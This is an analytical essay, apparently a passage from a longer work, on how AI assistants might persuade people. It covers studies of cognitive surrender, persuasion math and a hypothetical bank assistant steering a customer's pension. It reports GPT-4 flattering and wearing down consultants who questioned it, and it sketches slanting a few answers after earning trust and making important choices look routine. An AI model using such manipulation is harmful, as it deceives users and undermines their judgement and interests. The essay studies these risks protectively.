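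### Gaining trust before the important question

A persuader can gain people's trust by appearing to act against its own interests, but Petty and colleagues found a limit to this in two experiments. People trusted a speaker more when he took a position against his personal interests, and earlier research had linked such trust to paying less attention to the message. When the position went against the interests of the speaker's group, people were surprised but didn't trust him more, and they examined his message more closely.

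Suppose the bank's assistant advises the customer not to take out one of the bank's credit cards. If she responds as she would to a person who was honest against their own interests, she may not check what the assistant then tells her about pensions. If she sees the assistant as a representative of the bank acting against the bank's interests, she may become more attentive. The research concerned human speakers, so we can't tell from it which is more likely.

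The credit card advice may also be good. An assistant can earn trust by being useful for months, and the customer may have no reason to think its pension advice will be worse.

### What is cognitive surrender?

Other research has tested what people do when an AI system offers them an answer they could have worked out themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny *cognitive surrender*. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, like an accountant using a calculator. They regard AI as a third system of thought, outside the brain, that can support or replace a person's quick intuition and slower deliberation.

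Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments, recording their predictions in advance, with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions, such as the bat-and-ball problem, each have a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o as often as they liked, or not at all. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. It gave a short explanation in both cases.

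In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the assistant and 238 had it available. The third experiment added payment and feedback for some participants. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant set to be right | Assistant set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, without payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
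| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, having the assistant available raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 14 points when it was wrong (Shaw and Nave's abstract gives 15). These figures cover every question for which the assistant was available, and people opened it for only a little over half of them. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article based on the research, wrongly describes the figures as the effects of consulting the assistant.

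The effect of actually consulting it was probably larger. If the assistant made no difference when people left it closed, the average effects when they opened it were about

25.2 / 0.544 ≈ 46 points when it was right

and

14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points when it was wrong.

Someone with average ability would then be right about 92% of the time after consulting a correct assistant and about 19% after consulting a wrong one. This fits how often people followed the assistant, which was 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong.

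The assistant also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those who didn't. Some of this increase was justified, since their average accuracy was about 51% rather than 46%, but confidence rose more than twice as much. People whose assistant was wrong more often were not reliably less confident.

According to the heuristic-systematic model, an answer from a trusted source makes people as confident as they want to be, so they see no need to check it. Shaw adds in the Wharton article that human experts express doubt and sometimes admit they don't know, which prompts people to question them, whereas AI systems show few such signs.

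In the combined data, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times higher when the assistant was right than when it was wrong. Each additional standard deviation of trust in AI multiplied that ratio by 2.8. Each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, reduced it by only about a sixth, so this trait gave people only a little protection.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

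In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each question. Without the assistant, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. People who opened the assistant at least twice were about 60 points more accurate on questions it got right than on questions it got wrong, with or without the time limit. People with the time limit didn't open it more often.

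So time pressure made people worse at the puzzles without clearly making them more dependent on the assistant. There is some evidence of greater dependence, because in the combined data people under time pressure were less likely to catch an error after consulting the assistant (*p* = .044). The test is imperfect, though, because opening a chat takes time and Shaw and Nave counted any question that ran out of time as wrong.

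In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and entry to a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. Among frequent users, the gap in accuracy between questions the assistant got right and those it got wrong fell only from about 50 percentage points to 44.

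Compared with no assistance, wrong assistance lowered accuracy by about 12 points when people had no payment or feedback, and by about 19 when they had both. Chance could explain that difference, because the figures for working alone come from one question per person, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm. People who had them did better at the puzzles in general, so they caught more of the assistant's mistakes, but when the assistant was wrong they still did worse than they would have done alone.

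In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a few cents and immediate feedback raised unaided accuracy by 22 points. They didn't test payment and feedback separately, but I suspect feedback caused most of the gain, because even a month's income raised the Nairobi students' accuracy on similar puzzles by only about ten points. Feedback shows people that their first answers are often wrong, which gives them a reason to doubt the next one even if they care no more about it than before.

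If so, these results are weak evidence about whether higher stakes would help. The participants could earn only $1.40 plus the lottery. They also got quick feedback, which people making important decisions rarely get; the bank's customer, for example, may not find out for twenty years whether she chose well.

The tasks also differed from persuasion. Each puzzle had one correct answer, and participants had no existing opinion to defend. The assistant explained its answers, but nobody was arguing for a conclusion that served their own interests. The experiments therefore test whether people check an answer, not whether they can tell a strong argument for a pension fund from a weak one.

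### Did people really think less?

People who repeat an assistant's mistake may still have been thinking. In these experiments, the assistant's wrong answers were ones that people find tempting on their own, and people without the assistant got more than half the questions wrong. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave classify these cases as surrender. But many of these people would have made the same mistake alone, and some may have thought about the problem and found that the assistant's explanation matched their reasoning.

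The randomised comparison is better evidence. By the estimate above, consulting a wrong assistant caused about 27 extra errors per 100 cases. That effect is large but much smaller than 73, and even those errors could have come from a convincing explanation rather than a lack of thought.

Lee and colleagues tried to measure effort more directly in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their thinking and can't show whether confidence in AI caused the difference. Someone may also reasonably think less about a task because they know the AI does it well.

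Kosmyna and colleagues (*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, 2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine, or no tool. Connections between brain regions were weakest in the ChatGPT group. This is consistent with lower effort, but the sample was small and brain connectivity is an indirect measure of how carefully someone judges an argument. Some reduction in mental work is also unsurprising, because a person who has a machine write an essay has less writing to do.

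Reliance on AI might also reduce people's ability to judge for themselves. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study reporting that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies later performed worse without it. The study was observational, so something else may explain the decline. If people do lose skills this way, they could still care a great deal about a decision but be less able to judge it for themselves.

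Writing assistants come closer to persuasion because they can favour one side. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. Their posts and the opinions they later gave in a survey moved towards that answer.

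Lower effort is one possible reason, since accepting a suggestion saves people from finding their own argument. But they may also have found the suggested arguments convincing, or come to believe what they had written. The experiment shows that a writing assistant can influence opinions without openly trying to persuade anyone, but not whether it does so by making people think less.

### Relying on a source that is usually right

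Accepting an answer without checking it can be reasonable. People rely on doctors, maps and encyclopaedias, and could get little done if they checked everything. Participants in the puzzle experiments had no reason to suspect that the researchers had set the assistant to give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, and may even be the best policy when a system is more accurate than the person using it. Even an assistant that was wrong half the time slightly improved average accuracy in their first experiment.

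Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. Let *q* be the chance that the assistant is right, *k* the chance that a check would catch and correct a mistake, *L* the cost of a mistake and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

(1 − *q*) × *k* × *L* > *c*.

If an assistant is right 98% of the time and a check catches half its mistakes, checking every answer would catch a mistake about once in 100 answers. A check is then worthwhile only if the loss from a mistake would be more than 100 times the effort of checking. For a ten-minute check, that means a mistake would have to lose you more than about 17 hours. A sensible person might therefore accept a recipe without checking but would verify advice about a pension.

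Low effort is therefore a problem mainly when people don't adjust their effort to the stakes. The puzzle experiments can't show whether people make that adjustment, because none of the questions mattered much.

The formula also shows why someone might check very little when making an important decision. If the customer can't understand the fund's accounts, *k* is close to zero and spending longer on them makes little difference. She would do better to pay an independent adviser, who costs more but is more likely to find a mistake.

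Her estimate of *q* may also be wrong. The assistant may have answered 200 of her questions about budgeting and holidays, nearly all of them well. That record is decent evidence about its next answer on budgeting, but much weaker evidence about its answer on the pension fund, because the bank profits from a slanted answer there and gained nothing from slanting the others.

I think this is more worrying than an assistant that tells people a decision is unimportant. The customer can care deeply about her pension and still check nothing, because she has learned from experience that checking the assistant is a waste of time. This can happen without anyone changing how much she cares or giving her bad advice beforehand.

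Shaw and Nave suggest that designers could display confidence scores or other signs of uncertainty to encourage people to check. This might help when the designers want users to notice mistakes, but a bank that uses the assistant to sell its fund has a reason to leave such warnings out.

### Who chooses the low effort?

People often open a chatbot because they don't want to do the work themselves. In that case their low effort comes before the conversation, and the AI system hasn't persuaded them to think less.

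Some of Shaw and Nave's comparisons are open to this objection. In the second experiment, frequent users of the assistant trusted AI more and scored slightly lower on need for cognition than people who used it once or never, so some of the difference in their answers probably reflects differences between the people themselves. The first experiment avoids this problem because Shaw and Nave randomly assigned access to the assistant. Having access changed people's answers, although each person still chose whether to open it.

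A choice to save effort can be sensible at first but leave someone exposed later. The customer may have decided long ago to let the assistant handle routine financial questions. If the pension question comes up in the same chat window and gets a similarly friendly answer, she may not notice that it deserves more thought. None of the participants in these experiments had months of experience with the assistant, so the experiments can't show whether such habits carry over from trivial questions to important ones.

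### Can a conversation make people think more?

An AI system that challenged its users could lead them to put more effort into a judgement. Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* proposes that the main function of reasoning is to exchange arguments with other people. It holds that people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments for their own views but more demanding when they evaluate somebody else's, so disagreement should make them think more carefully than they would alone. The conversations with conspiracy believers may be an example, since the model answered each person's own evidence.

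The benefit depends on the user having an opposing argument to examine, and an assistant that agrees with her doesn't offer one. In the puzzle experiments, the wrong answers usually matched people's first intuition, so people had little reason to check them. An answer that contradicted their intuition might have made them more careful, as a clash between the message and the cue did in Maheswaran and Chaiken's experiments. Shaw and Nave also expect people to think more when an AI's answer surprises them.

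Disagreeing with an AI system can also go wrong. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts, including many in which the consultants questioned the model's suggestions.

GPT-4 typically responded by defending its original answer with more statistics and other information. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough and transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendliness. The researchers thought the exchanges began to resemble a sales pitch, although nobody had told the model to sell a particular brand.

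These consultants were making an effort, at least at first. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, said that a person may accept the answer because the model has persuaded them or because they are "simply beaten down enough". Insistence could plausibly wear someone out in this way, but Walsh does not report any measurement of the consultants' fatigue or how many gave in. The consultants also chose when to object, so those who objected most may have differed from the others or received worse answers. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently to criticism.

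The study suggests a practical problem with questioning an AI system inside the same conversation. Each time the user objects, the system they are trying to check makes more claims. In terms of the formula, checking then takes more effort but is not much more likely to reveal a mistake. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, which seems right whether or not insistence wears people down.

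### Would an AI persuader gain from reducing thought?

Shaw and Nave have shown that people adopt an AI assistant's wrong answers even when they could have avoided them by working alone. But none of the studies above shows an AI system reducing people's effort in order to persuade them. The assistant in the puzzle experiments never called a question unimportant or told anybody to hurry. GPT-4 did defend its recommendations to the consultants, but there is no evidence that it tried to tire them out.

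An assistant could behave this way without anyone planning it. If a company trains an assistant to make sales, and phrases like "you can always change it later" lead to more sales, training could make those phrases more common. The company might see only that sales had improved. To find out whether the phrases worked by reducing thought, researchers would have to vary them at random, with both strong and weak arguments, and measure how carefully people examined the case. If the phrases do reduce thought, the difference in persuasion between strong and weak arguments should be smaller when the assistant uses them.

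Reducing thought would not always help the persuader, however. In the 1976 experiments, distraction made strong arguments less persuasive. A system that can write arguments most people find convincing may be more persuasive if people think about them carefully. Under Chaiken and Ledgerwood's model, a trusted source should add to the effect of good arguments. Attitudes that come from careful thought should also last longer, although the evidence for this is limited.

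The bank would therefore do best if its customer read the assistant's case closely but didn't check the facts elsewhere. The assistant could encourage her to ask questions, answer each one in detail, and tell her it had already verified the figures. She might spend an hour on the decision and feel she had been thorough, although everything she knew about the fund came from the bank.

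## Does needing only one weakness help a persuader mainly in unimportant decisions?

The bank's assistant could try many ways of getting its customer to move her pension savings, such as playing on her fear of running out of money, mentioning that her neighbours have already switched, or showing her an impressive chart. The single-flaw argument is that only one of these has to work, so she has to see through all of them. If it is right, caring about the decision may not protect her much, because a persuader with a low chance of success each time can try more often.

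### Who has made the argument?

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes this argument about computer security in its web page *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*. It says defenders have to close every vulnerability in a program because they can't know which one attackers will find.

Three writers on AI safety have made related arguments about people. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, examined the assumption that if a badly behaved AI system found a way to gain lasting influence, people with well-behaved AI systems could use the same method. Persuasion may be an exception, because an AI system might talk people out of their goals, but they could not do the same to it.

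Wei Dai has argued that human values probably have something like adversarial examples, which in machine learning are inputs designed to make a system fail badly. He also suspects that attack is easier than defence. A persuader can check whether someone has changed their mind, but a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

Barnes argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that a persuader doesn't have to change someone's mind permanently in one conversation if it can become the source she trusts most and get her to come back before the effect wears off.

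None of these is quite the single-flaw argument. Dai comes closest, but he describes an imbalance in how easily each side can measure its success. Barnes's persuader needs trust in particular, so it can't use just any weakness it finds.

Two other pieces discuss trial and error more explicitly. In a 2026 opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper De Standaard, Ginis and Klein discuss scams and large-scale A/B testing, in which a company shows people different versions of a message and keeps the one that does best. They compare both to cracking a password by trying endless combinations. *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, a forum post, claims that social media platforms can discover unknown flaws in human thinking by the same method. Its main example is people's reluctance to consider ideas they associate with low-status people. The post makes its case very confidently but gives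 little evidence that any platform has done this.

### How much do repeated attempts help?

Suppose a persuader makes *n* attempts, each with the same chance *p* of success, and the result of one doesn't affect the others. They all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In an invented example, if each attempt has a probability *p* of 0.05 of persuading someone with low involvement, 20 attempts give the persuader a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If high involvement cuts *p* to 0.01, that chance falls to 18%, but 100 attempts bring it back to 63%. When *p* is small, the chance depends almost entirely on *p* multiplied by the number of attempts. A persuader can therefore make up for a fivefold cut in *p* with five times as many attempts, and extra attempts cost very little when the persuader is an AI system.

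This assumes that the person keeps listening. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a 10% chance of ending the exchange, because she loses patience or stops trusting the persuader. Call that chance *e*. Each attempt then succeeds with probability *p*, ends the exchange with probability (1 − *p*) × *e*, or leaves the persuader free to try again. However many attempts it makes, its chance of ever succeeding can't exceed

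*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *e*).

| Involvement | 20 attempts, nobody leaves | 100 attempts, nobody leaves | Any number of attempts, 10% chance that a failure ends the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (*p* = 0.05) | 64% | 99% | at most 34% |
| High (*p* = 0.01) | 18% | 63% | at most 9% |

If she is highly involved and might leave after a failed attempt, 20 attempts give the persuader about an 8% chance of success, and another 80 add only one percentage point. Persistence therefore can't cancel the effect of involvement when failure can drive her away.

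However, the limit depends heavily on how likely a failed attempt is to end the exchange. *Artificial Influence* (2023) raises the possibility that people will form ongoing relationships with increasingly humanlike AI systems, which would make those systems more persuasive. One reason could be that people are slow to leave a companion. If a failed attempt has only a 1% chance of ending the exchange, the limit under high involvement rises from 9% to 50%.

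Most experiments on AI persuasion report average changes in opinion, which don't reveal *p* or *e*. It's also unclear whether involvement raises or lowers *e*. A customer who cares about her pension may leave at the first bad argument, or she may keep talking because she needs an answer.

### Are people's weaknesses like flaws in software?

The results are very different if attempts aren't independent. Suppose half of people give way to 10% of attempts and the other half to none, so the average is still 5%. Twenty attempts then persuade 44% of people instead of 64%, and no number of attempts can persuade more than half. If 5% of people fall for every attempt and the rest for none, 20 attempts persuade no more people than one attempt does. Attempts by a single persuader are probably linked, since a customer who distrusts the bank's assistant has the same reason to doubt everything it tells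 her.

A persuader can also run out of good approaches. The bank has a limited number of arguments to make about a pension, and it will presumably start with the most promising one. If the first attempt has a 5% chance of working and each later one is a fifth less likely to work than the one before, the chance of eventual success never exceeds about 22%, however many attempts the bank makes.

The formula also assumes that a failed attempt leaves her unchanged, but it may put her on her guard. Petty and Cacioppo expected a poor argument to leave an attentive audience more opposed than before. *slightly super persuasion will do*, another forum post, reports a friend's objection that people, unlike software, adapt to new exploits and that society pushes back. The post replies that dictators such as Lenin and Napoleon gained enormous power anyway. But Lenin failed for years until a war gave him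 an opportunity, and the post accepts that most people with such ambitions fail. These examples show that resistance can be overcome, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens.

However, a persuader can make its mistakes before it meets the person it wants to persuade. One commenter on the post suggests testing different arguments on a simulation of the target to see which work best. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour to talk to an AI system and then report their opinions. The customer might then see only the approach that had worked best on others, with no failed attempts to learn from. This avoids both her growing suspicion and the chance that she leaves, but only to the extent that she resembles the people or the simulation the system practised on.

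The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give little sign that AI systems win by finding each person's particular weakness. The researchers told the systems to persuade by providing information, and the systems beat human persuaders on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Their advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups. A method that works on so many kinds of people doesn't look much like a search for individual weaknesses. Group averages could still hide such a search if each person was persuaded by a different claim among the 37 or so that the AI made in a typical conversation.

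A flaw in a program often works on every copy of it and can give an attacker full control. By contrast, a customer who accepts one bad argument has changed one belief, perhaps only slightly, and may change it back the next morning. Ginis and Klein add that software has an intended function and human thought doesn't, so it is much less clear what counts as exploiting a person. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) similarly suggests that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, for instance when someone selects facts to support a case. Some of a persuader's successes may therefore come from giving people good reasons.

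People are worse off than software in some ways. Ginis and Klein point out that a program has owners who will pay to protect it, and that cyberattacks eventually come to light. Someone whose belief has shifted may never notice, or may justify the new belief afterwards.

### Why important decisions may be safer

People can guard against their weaknesses without knowing what they are. If the customer never signs anything on the day she first hears of it and always asks an adviser whom the bank doesn't pay, those two habits protect her against the frightening forecast, the neighbours and the chart. Few people would go to that trouble over a razor, but many do over a pension or a house.

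Such checks reverse the single-flaw argument, because the bank has to get past every one of them while the customer needs only one to hold. Suppose the assistant has a 64% chance of winning her over in conversation, but she then waits a week, talks to her husband and sees an adviser. If each of these steps would stop half of all bad transfers, whatever the others did, the bank's chance falls to

0.64 × 0.5³ = 8%.

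Time helps her in another way, because attitudes that rest on a cue should, in theory, fade sooner than considered ones. Someone can buy a razor while the golfer's smile still influences them, but a pension transfer may take weeks, so the bank would have to keep renewing the impression.

Barnes offers an evolutionary reason to think that people are hard to manipulate when it matters. Early humans who were good at manipulating others and at resisting manipulation would have had an advantage, so we should not expect a short conversation with an untrusted stranger to change people's actions in important ways. Barnes also suggests that some beliefs are mainly a way of showing loyalty to a group, and that these are probably easier to change but affect what people do less. If so, a persuader could change many stated opinions without affecting many serious decisions.

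The evolutionary argument is reasonable for brief contact with someone a person has no reason to trust, but it is less reassuring about an assistant they have used every day for two years. Human ancestors also never met a speaker who could effortlessly produce dozens of relevant claims in 15 minutes.

The customer could also use her own AI assistant as a check. Christiano, in an exchange with Dai, argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one, so an assistant as capable as the bank's should be able to warn her. Dai doubted this would work for moral and philosophical questions, where nobody has a reliable way to tell a convincing mistake from progress. A pension is an easier case, because her assistant can look up the fund's charges and compare them with other funds' charges.

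All of this depends on the checks being separate from the persuader and from each other. Ginis and Klein cite the engineering company Arup, which lost $25 million in 2024 after criminals deceived an employee in Hong Kong during a video conference in which all the other participants were AI-generated. Hardly anyone would treat a payment of that size as trivial, and talking to colleagues is normally a sensible precaution, but here the supposed colleagues were part of the fraud. The customer would have a milder version of the same problem if her husband and her adviser had both consulted the bank's assistant.

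### Small choices that add up

Even if needing just one weakness helped a persuader only in unimportant decisions, those decisions could together have important results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shopping assistant helps a customer with 30 small purchases a week and, in 5% of them, steers her to a product that costs $4 more and is no better. She would overpay on 78 purchases a year, for a total of $312. She would probably refuse to pay that as a single fee, but she is never asked to decide on the total. If the company has ten million customers like her, it gains about $3 billion a year.

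Choices about what to read may matter more. An assistant that picks three news stories for her each morning makes nearly 1,100 choices in a year. No single choice is important enough to argue about, but by election day they may account for most of what she knows about a candidate. This can happen without anyone planning it. Ginis and Klein describe recommendation systems that select whatever holds people's attention, and argue that this gradually shapes what people believe.

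Small influences add up to a large one only if they mostly push the same way. When people get their news from several rival outlets, the slants may partly cancel out. If a single assistant selects all of someone's news, no other source offsets its slant. People also learn from some small mistakes but not others. A shopper may notice that an expensive coffee is no better than a cheaper one and stop buying it, but a reader can't easily notice a story she never saw.

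A persuader can also gain by reaching many people instead of influencing many choices. A scam that works on one person in 10,000 still finds about 100 victims among a million, each of whom may lose their savings. So the persuader can do very well even if most people are well protected in important decisions. *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that some people have already destroyed their lives under the influence of chatbots, and suggests that they are probably more mentally ill than average. Such cases show that AI systems can affect the most important decisions some people make, but not how a typical customer would respond to the bank.

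### Important decisions that begin as unimportant ones

People often decide whom to trust long before the question seems to matter. In one of Barnes's scenarios, an assistant gives a woman useful information about daily life, which she can see for herself is correct. She then comes to prefer its advice to her friends' on questions where she can't check the answer, and lets it summarise the news. Each step is sensible and has little downside for her. By the time she asks about her pension, she may already have made the most important choice, which is whom to trust.

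The author of *Clown Attacks* imagines a deliberate version of this. A social media platform could show people what is really popular 98% of the time to earn their trust, and use the other 2% to decide what becomes popular. The post contains no evidence that a platform has done so, but the numbers show how hard it would be to catch. If 2% of an assistant's answers are slanted and a careful user checks 20 of them at random, her chance of finding at least one slanted answer is

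1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

The single-flaw formula applies here with the roles reversed, because she now needs to find only one flaw in the persuader. Her chance of finding one may be lower in practice, since a dishonest company would slant the answers that are hardest to check. But if a thousand customers each check 20 answers and can tell one another what they find, the company is almost certain to be caught. A business that depends on its reputation has good reason to worry about that, but a scammer who will be gone by next month does not.

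Trust isn't the only decision whose importance people can miss. The customer may study every page about the pension fund, then tick a box that lets the bank move her money between funds without asking her. Suppose she makes 50 decisions a year with serious consequences and recognises each of them as serious 95% of the time. The chance that she overlooks at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

A persuader that could identify the decision she had overlooked could concentrate on it, and a bank's assistant with access to her accounts might well be able to identify it. It might also try to make an important choice look routine. In either case, it would exploit a weakness in her judgement of what deserves attention, and her caution about pensions wouldn't help.

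The claim that the advantage is confined to unimportant decisions is therefore ambiguous. It is much more plausible if "unimportant" means low involvement than if it means low stakes.

Caring about a decision doesn't make every kind of attempt less likely to succeed, either. The involved students in the razor experiment resisted the athletes but not the made-up test results. Suppose 19 of the bank's 20 attempts rely on cues, and each has a 1% chance of working on an involved customer. The other is a made-up record of the fund's performance, with a 30% chance. The bank's overall chance is then

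1 − 0.99¹⁹ × 0.70 ≈ 42%,

compared with 18% if all 20 attempts had relied on cues. Adding another 19 cues would raise it to 52%, but making the false record convincing enough to work half the time would raise it to 59%. Against someone who cares, the bank may gain more from one good lie than from a long search for weaknesses.
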